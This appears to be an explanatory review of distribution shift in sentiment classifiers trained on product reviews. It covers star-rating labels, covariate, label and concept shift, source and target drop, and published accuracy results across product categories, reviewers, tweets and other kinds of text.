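# Distribution shift in sentiment classifiers trained on product reviews

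## What does a review sentiment classifier learn, and what can change after training?

Sentiment classification is the task of automatically deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Shops, hotels, universities and social scientists use it on reviews and comments too numerous for anyone to read. Almost all sentiment classifiers are now programs built with machine learning. Developers collect texts labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as often as possible, without anyone writing rules about which words count as praise.

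Developers then measure accuracy on texts that they held back from the same collection. That accuracy applies to future use only if future texts resemble the collection. Often they do not, because a shop adds new products, different customers arrive, or time passes. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, noted early on that people express sentiment differently in different domains and that labelling texts for every domain is impractical.

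### Stars as labels

Reviews became the usual training material because reviewers label their own text with a star rating. A website with a million reviews therefore holds a million labelled examples that no researcher had to annotate. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *DynaSent* that most sentiment datasets derive from customer reviews, and suspect that the field relies on them too heavily.

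To train a classifier with two outputs, researchers must turn five star levels into two classes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) does this with a cut point. With the cut at three, reviews with four or five stars are positive, reviews with one or two are negative, and the paper drops three-star reviews. With the cut at 2.5, three-star reviews count as positive. Researchers were dropping middling reviews as early as 2002. The lecture slides *Classification in the wild* describe a film-review dataset from that year with 700 strongly positive and 700 strongly negative reviews, whose creators treated all other reviews as neutral and discarded them. Other researchers keep three-star reviews as a neutral class, or train the classifier to predict all five levels.

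Leaving out three-star reviews makes the task easier than it is in use, where a classifier still has to label them. Keeping them as a neutral class creates a different problem, because that class is harder to predict. Potts and colleagues trained a three-class model and scored it by F1, which combines the share of a class's members the model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. On Yelp reviews it scored about 90 for the positive class and 89 for the negative, but 59 for the neutral. On Amazon reviews the neutral score was 54. They attribute the low neutral scores to the labels, since a three-star review may contain no opinion or may contain both strong praise and strong complaint.

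Star ratings outside the middle of the scale are also a noisy record of what a text expresses. Vega Barajas (2026), in *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol*, compared star-derived labels with human readers' labels on 3,000 reviews of teachers. The labels agreed in 82% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), and the neutral class was again the weakest.

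*Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure on weaker evidence. A sentiment model's labels disagreed with the star ratings in 18.6% of 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions. But the model was right on only 83% of 300 hand-labelled reviews, so its own mistakes could account for much of that figure. The two largest groups of mismatches were three-star reviews the model labelled positive (38%) and four- or five-star reviews it labelled neutral (28%). Mismatches were also about twice as common for museums (26.3%) as for national parks (12.8%). If that gap is real, and not caused by the model misclassifying more museum reviews, then the meaning of a star depends partly on what people are reviewing.

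Some published error rates for the standard test sets are much lower, but they address a narrower question. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that 2.9% of labels are wrong in the IMDb film-review test set and 3.9% in a large Amazon set. An algorithm first flagged suspicious labels, 1,310 of the 25,000 in IMDb, and five crowd workers then judged each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. This was true of 725 IMDb labels, but in 552 of those cases the workers reached no majority for another label either, so most of these "errors" are reviews that people read differently. The Amazon figure is extrapolated from 1,000 checked reviews and covers only reviews with one, three or five stars. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that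 the workers' agreement on the Amazon reviews had a kappa of 0.014, practically chance, which rose to 0.556 under a redesigned procedure. Both percentages are therefore rough, as they omit every wrong label that the algorithm failed to flag and include some labels that a more careful reader might have accepted.

### Kinds of classifier

The oldest classifiers still in use are word-count models. They ignore word order and represent a review by how often each word occurs, usually with a correction known as TF-IDF that gives less weight to words found in many reviews. Training then assigns every word a number. In logistic regression, the version that González and colleagues use, the predicted probability of a positive label is

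p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where x₁ is the corrected count of the first word in the vocabulary, w₁ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. "Excellent" receives a positive weight because it occurs mostly in positive training reviews, and a word that merely happens to keep the same company receives one too. In their experiments the vocabulary consists of words that appear at least three times in 5,000 training reviews. Any other word has no weight and contributes nothing, however strong an opinion it carries.

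A transformer is a neural network that represents each word according to the words around it, so it represents "good" differently when "not" comes before it. Its developers first pretrain it on a large body of general text, typically by making it predict missing words. To fine-tune it, other researchers add a small output layer for the sentiment classes and continue training on labelled reviews, which changes the network's weights. Potts and colleagues fine-tuned a model called RoBERTa on 3 million Amazon reviews and 650,000 Yelp reviews, among other data. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models ranging from DistilBERT, with 66 million adjustable parameters, to DeBERTa-large, with 435 million, all small by present standards. A variant that needs less computation, the frozen encoder, leaves the pretrained weights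 unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on the network's output.

Prompted language models need no sentiment training. The user gives a large general-purpose model an instruction and a review, and the model replies with a label. The prompt may include a handful of labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting), and the model's weights don't change in either case. Because there is no source training data in the usual sense, Calderon and colleagues count it as a domain shift when the examples in the prompt come from a different domain than the review.

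Vega Barajas compared word counts, frozen encoders and prompted models on two sentiment tasks, one labeled by a human annotator and the other by star ratings. On the 233 human-labeled Spanish comments, the inexpensive model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an F1 of 0.92 without any examples, compared with 0.81 for word counts and 0.86 for the better frozen encoder. On the star-labeled English reviews, Haiku without examples scored 0.67, level with word counts and behind the frozen encoder at 0.73, and it caught up only when given examples. The stronger and costlier Claude Opus 4.8 did no better. The comparison is imperfect because the trained classifiers had 31,500 English training reviews but fewer than a thousand Spanish comments, and the prompted models ran on a smaller English test sample.

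Still, a classifier trained on stars plausibly learns both what a text expresses and how the people in that collection hand out stars. A model prompted without examples can use only the text. Vega Barajas's remark that a classifier cannot exceed the agreement between stars and human labels seems too strong, because a model that has learned reviewers' rating habits could in principle predict their stars better than a human reader does. Those habits may also differ in the next collection.

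### Covariate, label and concept shift

Calderon and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of review text X and label Y. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where people use the classifier. A domain shift occurs whenever the source and target have different joint distributions.

A domain can be a single reviewer rather than a product category. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats each reviewer as a domain. It represents the training data as a mixture, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of reviewer d's reviews and q_d is that reviewer's share of the data. The test data are a mixture with different shares. They can include a reviewer the classifier never saw, whose training share was zero, or give more weight to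 a familiar one, for example by raising that reviewer's share from 1% to 20%.

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) describes which texts occur, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given text is positive. P(Y) is the share of each class, and P(X|Y) describes how people write when they are pleased or displeased. The kind of shift depends on which of these stay fixed.

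In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a shop that trained its classifier on book reviews starts selling blenders, and customers write "the motor burned out after a week". Such a sentence rarely appears in a book review, but it would be a complaint there too, so the correct label is the same. The classifier may still get it wrong because its training data contained almost nothing about motors burning out. González and colleagues give such sparsely covered regions of the input space as one reason predicted probabilities go wrong.

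In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Suppose that a faulty batch of phone chargers raises the share of negative reviews from 10% to 40%, while the complaints read just as complaints did before. It may seem that a classifier has nothing to fear from this, but Bayes' rule shows otherwise. If π is the share of positive reviews, the odds that a given text is positive become

odds in target = odds in source × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] ÷ [π_S / (1 − π_S)].

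In the star counts from González and colleagues, about 82% of Amazon book reviews are positive when three-star reviews are excluded, compared with 70% of electronics reviews, so the correction factor from books to electronics is about 0.52. If class shares were the only difference, a text with a 50% chance of being positive as a book review would have a 34% chance as an electronics review. A classifier that keeps the threshold it used for books will therefore label too many borderline electronics reviews as positive.

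In concept shift, the same wording gets a different label. "Very quiet" is praise for a dishwasher and a complaint about a loudspeaker, and if that is the whole review, the text does not show which is meant. Differences in rating habits have the same effect. One reviewer may give four stars with the comment "decent, does the job", while another gives three. González and colleagues produce concept shift artificially by moving the cut point between training and testing, so that identical reviews change class while P(X) stays the same. Concept shift changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), whereas label shift changes P(Y|X), as the calculation with books and electronics shows, but not P(X|Y). González and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, because the old data cannot reveal that the meaning of a label has changed. Detecting that change requires new labelled examples.

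Real changes rarely fit one definition. Going from books to electronics brings new vocabulary, a lower share of positive reviews and quite possibly different expectations of what deserves five stars. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift is insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a wider type, factorizable joint shift, that includes both. A single change can also meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. González and colleagues give the example of two classes whose examples never overlap, where changing the class shares changes P(X) while every example keeps its label with certainty. They remove the ambiguity by requiring that P(X|Y) also change in covariate shift.

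According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift under the paper's assumptions. If the word "broken" becomes twice as common in a stream of unlabelled reviews, more customers may be unhappy, or the shop may have begun to sell repair kits and grateful buyers may be writing about the broken lamps they fixed. The word frequencies are consistent with both explanations, which require opposite corrections. González and colleagues tested six methods for estimating the share of positive reviews in unlabelled text and found none that handled every kind of shift they simulated.

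### Source drop and target drop

The obvious way to measure the harm is to compare a classifier's score at home with its score abroad. Calderon and colleagues argue that this comparison can mislead, because some domains are harder than others for any classifier. They use three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source, TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target, and ST the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target. From these follow

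- source drop: SD = SS − ST
- target drop: TD = TT − ST
- in-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

Subtracting the target drop from the source drop gives (SS − ST) − (TT − ST) = SS − TT, so SD = TD + IDD. The source drop is therefore the sum of the loss relative to training on the target and the difference in difficulty between the two domains.

The paper's toy example has three domains. A model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C. A model trained on A scores 75 on both B and C. The table gives the scores for all six transfers between domains.

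| Trained on → tested on | SS | TT | ST | SD | TD | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A → C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| B → A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| B → C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| C → A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 | −20 |
| C → B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 5 | −10 |

The source drop alone doesn't show how much better training data would help. A's model loses 15 points on both B and C. On B, a model trained on B would have scored 80, so better training data could recover 5 of the 15 points, and the other 10 reflect B's difficulty. On C, a model trained on C reaches only 70, which is 5 points below A's model. Better training data can also help when the score rises. C's model scores 10 points higher on A than on C, but 10 points lower than a model trained on A.

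A negative target drop means that a model trained on another domain outperforms one trained on the target domain itself. Calderon and colleagues compare this to mathematics problems. A model trained on elementary problems may solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate-level set may fail to learn even those because the material is too hard. Similarly, if a domain's star ratings are careless, a classifier for its reviews might do better when trained on a domain with cleaner ratings.

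Over all six transfers the average source drop and the average target drop are both 2.5 points. That has to be so when every domain serves equally often as source and as target, because the in-domain differences then cancel. If a study picks only harder targets, as in A → B, A → C and B → C, the average source drop is 15 while the average target drop is below 2. Calderon and colleagues also show that, for source and target drawn independently,

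Var(SD) − Var(TD) = 2 · [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)].

If a transferred model's score follows the difficulty of the target domain more closely than that of the source, the source drop will vary more than the target drop across domain pairs, and a few pairs will estimate it less reliably. They advise reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible.

Following the advice is difficult because computing the target drop requires enough labelled target reviews to train a model, and anyone who had those would probably just use that model. The target drop also depends on the number of reviews, since a small target training set lowers TT and makes the transferred model look better than it is. For sentiment, Calderon and colleagues used 10,000 training reviews for each of their six domains and kept class shares equal across domains, which removes label shift. When they let the shares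 vary in another task, question answering, the average loss of RoBERTa-large rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6 points to almost 14. Results from balanced benchmarks may therefore understate the worst cases in practice.

### The main datasets

Blitzer and colleagues' 2007 collection of Amazon reviews is the most used for studying transfer between products. It covers four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus several thousand more that serve as unlabelled text. The equal split in every domain rules out label shift by design. Calderon and colleagues used five Amazon product categories (appliances, beauty, books, games and software) and added airline reviews as a sixth domain.

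Two far larger Amazon collections followed. The 2018 version, by Ni, Li and McAuley, holds over 233 million reviews with text, score and timestamp, according to *Beyond Retrieval* (2024), which builds on part of it. Koh and colleagues count 2,586 reviewers in the Amazon portion of WILDS, an extract of 539,502 reviews. *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (2024) introduced the 2023 version, with 571.5 million reviews by 54.5 million users of 48.2 million products. It continues the older data, which end in October 2018, through September 2023. Because the reviews are dated, researchers can train a classifier on one period and test it on another.

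Yelp reviews concern restaurants and other local businesses. According to Potts and colleagues, Yelp first released its academic dataset in 2010 and has enlarged it several times, and by 2020 it contained more than 8 million reviews. The IMDb dataset consists of 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing. It labels reviews of one to four stars out of ten as negative and seven to ten as positive, and leaves out those in between.

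Unlike the other datasets, Sentiment140 contains no reviews. Go, Bhayani and Huang, then at Stanford University, assembled it in 2009 from 1.6 million tweets. They labelled tweets with a smiling emoticon positive and those with a frowning one negative, then deleted the emoticons before training. When a model trained on Amazon reviews is applied to these tweets, the text is shorter, more informal and about any subject, and the labels are based on emoticons instead of star ratings.

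## How much accuracy is lost on other products, other reviewers and other kinds of text?

### Books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances

Researchers have studied shifts between product categories for longer than any other shift in sentiment classification. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira used their 2007 collection of Amazon reviews from four domains to test structural correspondence learning, a way of adapting a classifier with unlabelled text. Testing such a method requires measuring how well a classifier does without it, and the field's early estimates of lost accuracy come from those baselines. The classifiers used then are now outdated, but later work found much the same pattern across the collection's twelve ordered pairs of source and target domains.

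Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, report results for all twelve source-target pairs. They trained a logistic regression on 1,600 labelled source reviews, using single words and pairs of adjacent words as features, and applied it unchanged to all 2,000 labelled reviews of each other domain. They averaged the results over five different splits of the source reviews. The classifier was right on 73.1% of target reviews. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, because half of the labelled reviews in each domain are positive.

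Accuracy was about 82% in both directions between electronics and kitchen appliances, and 74% one way and 76% the other between books and DVDs. It averaged 70.4% across the eight transfers between these two pairs, and was lowest, at 67.7%, for a classifier trained on kitchen appliances and used on books. The obvious explanation is vocabulary. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) give typical phrases such as "packed with fascinating info" in praise of a book and "leaking on my countertop" in a complaint about a kitchen product. The word "leaking" will appear rarely, if ever, in the reviews used to train a word-count model on books.

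Measuring the loss requires comparing the 73% accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the target, which might not do much better. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) compares source-trained with target-trained logistic regression on 27,677 reviews from the same four categories. The error rates differ by up to 10 points. That study counts three-star reviews as negative, so its figures are not exactly comparable with Ziser and Reichart's.

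Even for the same pair of product categories, accuracy figures vary between papers. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) uses a version of the data with 6,000 labelled reviews per domain and reports an average of 77.1% for logistic regression, four points more than Ziser and Reichart found. Its figure is five points higher than theirs for classifiers trained on book reviews and tested on DVD reviews, but lower for those trained on kitchen appliances and tested on electronics. Ziser and Reichart warn that comparisons between papers are unreliable because preprocessing, data splits and classifiers differ. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. In the 2020 results, a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads words in order from both ends, averaged 83.5%, six points above logistic regression on the same data.

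### Twenty product categories

Sheoran, Kanojia and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, extended the exercise to twenty Amazon categories, which gives 380 transfers. They drew 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews from each category, trained an LSTM (like the BiLSTM, but reading in one direction only) on 8,000 of them, and used the other 2,000 to measure accuracy within the category. They publish every accuracy, within and across categories, so readers can work out the target drop for each pair.

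Four of their categories roughly match the 2007 domains, with "movies and TV" replacing DVDs and "home and kitchen" replacing kitchen appliances. The table lists their results beside Ziser and Reichart's, in order of target drop. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points and calculated before rounding.

| Source → target | Logistic regression (Ziser and Reichart) | LSTM (Sheoran and colleagues) | LSTM trained on the target | Target drop of the LSTM |
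|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics → kitchen | 82.4 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 3.5 |
| Books → films | 76.0 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 4.6 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 81.6 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| Films → books | 73.6 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 6.1 |
| Electronics → films | 69.2 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 9.6 |
| Kitchen → films | 70.2 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 9.6 |
| Films → kitchen | 73.2 | 76.9 | 87.0 | 10.1 |
| Kitchen → books | 67.7 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 13.1 |
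| Films → electronics | 70.9 | 71.7 | 85.2 | 13.5 |
| Books → kitchen | 74.0 | 73.4 | 87.0 | 13.6 |
| Electronics → books | 67.9 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 13.7 |
| Books → electronics | 70.0 | 65.9 | 85.2 | 19.3 |

The same three transfers have the highest accuracy in both studies. The LSTM's target drop averages 5.0 points for transfers within the two groups and 12.8 points for transfers between them. On the eight transfers between groups, the LSTM was on average only 1.4 points more accurate than Ziser and Reichart's model, which had a fifth of the training data and ignored word order beyond adjacent pairs. The samples differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that more reviews from the wrong domain did little to help classifiers of this generation.

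Over all twenty categories, the LSTM averaged 85.6% accuracy when trained and tested on the same category and 75.7% when tested on a different one, a loss of about 10 points. In all 380 transfers, a model trained on the target category was more accurate than the one trained on a different category. The smallest gap was 0.3 points, for a model trained on patio and garden reviews and tested on tools and home improvement.

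Sheoran and colleagues summarise each category by its average source drop, the average accuracy its model loses on other categories. This ranges from 4.0 points for tools to 23.2 for shoes, and they take the high figure as evidence that the choice of source is critical. But the shoe model scored 95.5% on shoes, whereas the other nineteen categories' own models averaged 85.1%, so 10.4 of the 23.2 points arise because the other categories are harder. The remaining 12.8 points are the average target drop, which is how far the shoe model falls short of those categories' own models. For tools, the average target drop is 7.6 points, higher than the source drop of 4.0, because tool reviews are harder than most. Ranked by target drop, music is the worst source, at 14.1 points, and office products are the best, at 7.3.

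The choice of source matters, and this is clearer from the accuracies on a single target. On electronics reviews, the music model was 64.7% accurate and the tools model 80.9%. Common sense is only a rough guide to the best source. Sheoran and colleagues report that automotive products are the best source for clothing, but their own results show higher accuracy for sports and outdoors (84.0%) than for automotive (81.5%). Their general point still holds, because the shoe model ranked only thirteenth of nineteen on clothing, although clothing was the best source for shoes.

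They also tested whether text similarity can identify good sources in advance. Of their eleven measures, the most successful for short lists compares the average vectors of each category's reviews, produced by a pretrained sentence encoder. On average, its five suggestions for a target included 3.2 of the five best sources, compared with 1.3 for random choice.

The exact losses should be treated with caution for two reasons. Sheoran and colleagues trained in large batches to save time, though they say smaller batches gave better accuracy. The scores for shoes (95.5%) and clothing (93.7%) are also oddly high, since no other category exceeds 88.2%. These reviews may be unusually formulaic, or some texts may appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the in-domain score. Without these two categories, the average drop is smaller but still about 9 points.

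### Predicting stars with BERT

Koh and colleagues repeated the category experiment with BERT, an early transformer, but had it predict the exact number of stars, which is harder. They fine-tuned the model on up to a million reviews from four Amazon categories (books, movies and TV, home and kitchen, and electronics). It was right on 75.4% of held-out reviews from these four categories. It scored higher than that on 18 of the 23 categories it had not seen in training, with a maximum of 91.2% for gift cards.

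Koh and colleagues also trained models on the target categories, because looking only for a drop below the original score would suggest that changing products does little harm. They report two comparisons with these models in detail.

| Target category | Four-category model on its own categories | Four-category model on the target | Model trained on the target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
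| Clothing, shoes and jewelry | 75.4 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Pet supplies | 75.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 | −1.4 | 2.0 |

This classifier's accuracy is only 0.2 points lower on clothing reviews than on reviews from the original four categories, because stars are easier to predict from clothing reviews. A model trained on clothing reaches 83.0%, which is 7.6 points more than the four-category model achieves on its original categories. In the notation introduced earlier, SD = TD + IDD becomes 0.2 = 7.8 − 7.6, so the easiness of the target almost cancels the loss from the shift. A company that saw only the 0.2-point drop might reasonably do nothing, but its classifier would mislabel about 25 of every 100 clothing reviews, while one trained on clothing would mislabel 17.

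For pet supplies, the source drop is negative, meaning the classifier appears to improve, and the target drop is only 2.0 points. That figure could be partly chance, since the test samples contain at most about 1,000 reviews per category, which gives a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. The four-category model, for example, scored 75.2% on one sample of clothing reviews and 72.6% on a second. Sampling error of this size is too small to explain a gap of 7.8 points. The loss on clothing was also large in Sheoran and colleagues' experiments, where models trained on other products trailed the clothing model by 15.6 points on average.

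Koh and colleagues found smaller gaps, or none, for most of the other categories, but they caution that this does not rule out real losses. The four-category model was trained on a million reviews, while a model for a small category could train only on that category's reviews, in some cases far fewer. Too little target data makes the target drop too small, so the shortage could hide a loss in these categories but could not explain the one found for clothing.

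The experiment does not show how much of the clothing gap comes from differences in wording and how much from differences in how reviewers assign stars. Clothing reviewers may give three stars to a well-made shirt that runs small, while readers with a similarly mixed opinion of a novel may give it four.

### Other reviewers

A classifier may also be applied to reviews of familiar products by new people. The Amazon part of Koh and colleagues' benchmark isolates this change. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, again to predict one to five stars. They then tested it on 75 reviews from each of many people who had written none of the training reviews.

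The model was right 71.9% of the time on these new reviewers. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues focus on the reviewer at the 10th percentile; the model is less accurate for a tenth of reviewers. It was right on 53.8% of that person's reviews, or about 40 out of 75.

Most of the 18-point gap between average accuracy (71.9%) and 10th-percentile accuracy (53.8%) on new reviewers comes from differences between reviewers that also exist among those in the training data. Koh and colleagues tested the model on other reviews by people in the training data and found accuracy of 74.7% on average and 57.3% at the 10th percentile, a gap of 17.4 points. For new reviewers, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on average and 3.5 points lower at the 10th percentile.

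Some of that difference is luck, because 75 reviews is a small sample. If every review had the same 71.9% chance of a correct prediction, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points among new reviewers, which leaves nearly 12 for real differences between reviewers. An unequal mix of star ratings doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the 10th percentile fell slightly, to 52.0%, when Koh and colleagues gave the rarer ratings more weight in training.

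They suggest that some people may write reviews from which no model could infer the rating. An example is someone who writes "Arrived on time" under both five-star and two-star ratings. Others may use the stars in a consistent but unusual way, so that a model trained only on their reviews would predict their ratings well. Separating these cases would require the target drop for each reviewer, but Koh and colleagues note that people with so few reviews do not provide enough text to train on. The 53.8% therefore mixes both kinds of reviewer.

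Accuracy also varies between reviewers on Yelp, but less than on Amazon. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about a million Yelp reviews by 11,856 people and measured an accuracy of 71.5% for the average reviewer and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With only 25 test reviews per person, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, so the measured figure is about 4 points lower than chance would explain, compared with nearly 12 on Amazon. Training on far more reviewers may have helped the Yelp model, but it was also larger, and its reviews covered a narrower range of businesses.

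A shop that only wants the average opinion of a product can tolerate accuracy that varies between customers, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. This variation is a more serious problem for a researcher comparing individuals, because a difference between two people's scores may reflect how accurately the classifier scores each person's writing.

### Larger fine-tuned models and harder targets

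Calderon and colleagues tested larger and newer transformers on positive and negative reviews from their five Amazon categories and the airline domain. They paired each of the six domains as source with each of the other five as target, which gives 30 transfers. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for the two largest models they fine-tuned for sentiment.

| Model | Average within a domain | Average across domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
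|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

An average loss of 2 or 3 points is far smaller than the 10 points in the LSTM study. The domains differ, but the training sets are of similar size (10,000 reviews here, 8,000 there), so pretraining is the most likely reason for the improvement. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large make far fewer errors both within and across domains, but a change of domain still multiplies their errors by a similar factor. The LSTM made about 14 errors per 100 reviews within a category and 24 across categories, an increase of roughly 70%. If one treats the shortfall from a perfect F1 as an error rate, which is approximately right when the classes are balanced, RoBERTa-large goes from 4.2 to 7.2 errors per 100 reviews, also an increase of about 70%, and DeBERTa-large goes from 3.8 to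 5.9, or 56%.

Some transfers are also much worse than the averages suggest. For RoBERTa-large, one of the 30 transfers has a target drop of 19.8 points, and the other 29 average 2.4. A company moving its classifier to one new domain can't judge its risk well from the average unless it knows whether its case resembles the outlier.

Across the seven language tasks in their study, Calderon and colleagues reach the more reassuring conclusion that large source drops often do come from harder targets, so models are less fragile than those drops suggest. Their main evidence is how closely the source drop follows the in-domain difference, measured by R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Among fine-tuned models, R² is 0.96 for generating questions from a text, 0.95 for summarisation and 0.83 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

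For sentiment the correlation is only 0.34. Even that overstates the case, because the source drop is the sum of the target drop and the in-domain difference, and a sum tends to correlate with its parts. The worst cases are also evidence against applying the claim to sentiment. If harder targets caused the largest losses, the worst source drop should exceed the worst target drop, as it does in most of the other tasks. For sentiment, averaged over the fine-tuned models, the worst source drop is about 13 points and the worst target drop is about 17. So in the most damaging transfers, the transferred model failed on reviews that were not especially difficult, since a model trained on the target would have done well on them.

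Differences in vocabulary are a better guide to these losses. Calderon and colleagues compared the word frequencies of each pair of domains using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge. For fine-tuned sentiment models, this divergence has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the target drop, the highest of the seven tasks, and 0.43 with the source drop. With six domains, a few pairs can dominate the correlation. Airline reviews are unlike the other domains, and transfers to or from them might account for both the worst drops and much of the correlation.

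Their warning about harder targets applies to individual cases, such as the shoe model in Sheoran and colleagues' study, where nearly half of the average source drop came from the difficulty of the other categories. Koh and colleagues' clothing result shows the opposite error, in which an easy target hides a real loss. For review classifiers, this second error deserves at least as much attention, because accuracy doesn't visibly fall and so nobody has a reason to investigate.

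### From reviews to blogs, tweets and patient comments

All the transfers so far have been from one set of reviews to another. Ziser and Reichart also tested their four product classifiers on 7,086 sentences from blogs. Average accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 73.1% on reviews of other products. The three trained on books, electronics and kitchen appliances scored between 61.6% and 62.7%. Because 56% of the sentences are positive, labelling every sentence positive would have been only about six points less accurate than these three.

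The classifier trained on DVD reviews, however, scored 74.7% on the blogs, slightly better than it did on books, electronics or kitchen appliances. The format of the text therefore can't explain all of the lost accuracy. Perhaps bloggers write about films, or subjects that call for similar words, more often than they write about kitchen appliances. Accuracy on the same blog sentences differed by 13 points depending on the topic of the training reviews.

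Tweets became the standard test of how well classifiers trained on reviews transfer to a very different kind of text. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) pairs the four Amazon domains with tweets from SemEval, a series of shared evaluation tasks, to test adaptation methods on large domain gaps. Human annotators had labelled the tweets positive, negative or neutral, and the study removes the neutral ones so that the labels match those of the reviews. This is necessary for a fair comparison of methods, but, like leaving out three-star reviews, it makes the task easier than it is in practice.

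Estienne, Vera and Rey Vega (2023), in *Cross-domain Sentiment Classification in Spanish*, kept all five levels of sentiment. They collected 487,368 product reviews from MercadoLibre, an online marketplace, in seven Latin American countries. They balanced these by star rating within each country and product group, so that a classifier could not learn to associate a country or a type of product with low ratings. They trained a BiLSTM and a Spanish version of BERT on these reviews and tested both on Spanish Amazon reviews, film reviews and tweets. Both models performed well on the Amazon reviews, but Estienne and colleagues describe the results on film reviews and tweets without further training as very poor.

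The change of domain explains only part of that failure, because models trained on the targets themselves also did badly. BERT reached an F1 of 0.59 after training on Amazon reviews, but only 0.39 after training on the tweets and 0.28 after training on the film reviews. Random guessing among five equally common levels would score about 0.20. Shortage of data is part of the explanation, since the Amazon training set has 200,000 reviews, against 5,192 tweets and 3,290 film reviews. But when Estienne and colleagues trained BERT first on the full set of product reviews and then on the target, it reached only 0.40 on tweets and 0.31 on film reviews. The source drop is therefore large, but the target drop must be much smaller, since even the best available models for these targets were weak. Film reviews were at least as difficult as tweets, although they resemble product reviews in form.

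Measuring both kinds of drop requires labelled data from both domains, which some newer work provides. *Mixed Feelings* (2025), from the University of Oslo, studies comments by Norwegian patients about their general practitioners and psychiatric care. Annotators labelled each sentence positive, negative, mixed or neutral. The study compares classifiers trained on these comments, on professional critics' reviews from Norwegian news publishers, and on both. Published reviews are plentiful and labelled patient comments are scarce, so a health service would need less annotation if reviews could replace some of the comments in training.

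*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tests transfer in the opposite direction, towards product reviews. It adds small correction classifiers to Qwen language models, trains some on tweets and others on sentences from film reviews, and tests them all on the same 20,000 Amazon reviews, half of them positive. The prompt, the network layer that supplies the classifier's features, the classifier's weights and the decision rule all stay as they were on the source data. The Amazon labels are used only after the predictions are final. These precautions matter because an experimenter who tries several settings and keeps the one that does best on the target has in effect used target labels, and will report a smaller loss of accuracy than a real user would experience.

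Applied researchers often don't measure the effect of this mismatch. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) analyses app-store reviews with a RoBERTa model that its developers had trained on about 124 million tweets. The study acknowledges that app reviews can be much more formal than tweets, and relies on manual verification to limit the resulting errors. A hand-labelled sample is a sensible safeguard if it is random, because it gives a direct estimate of accuracy on the target text, which the study's conclusions depend on.

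## Which words mislead a classifier outside its training domain?

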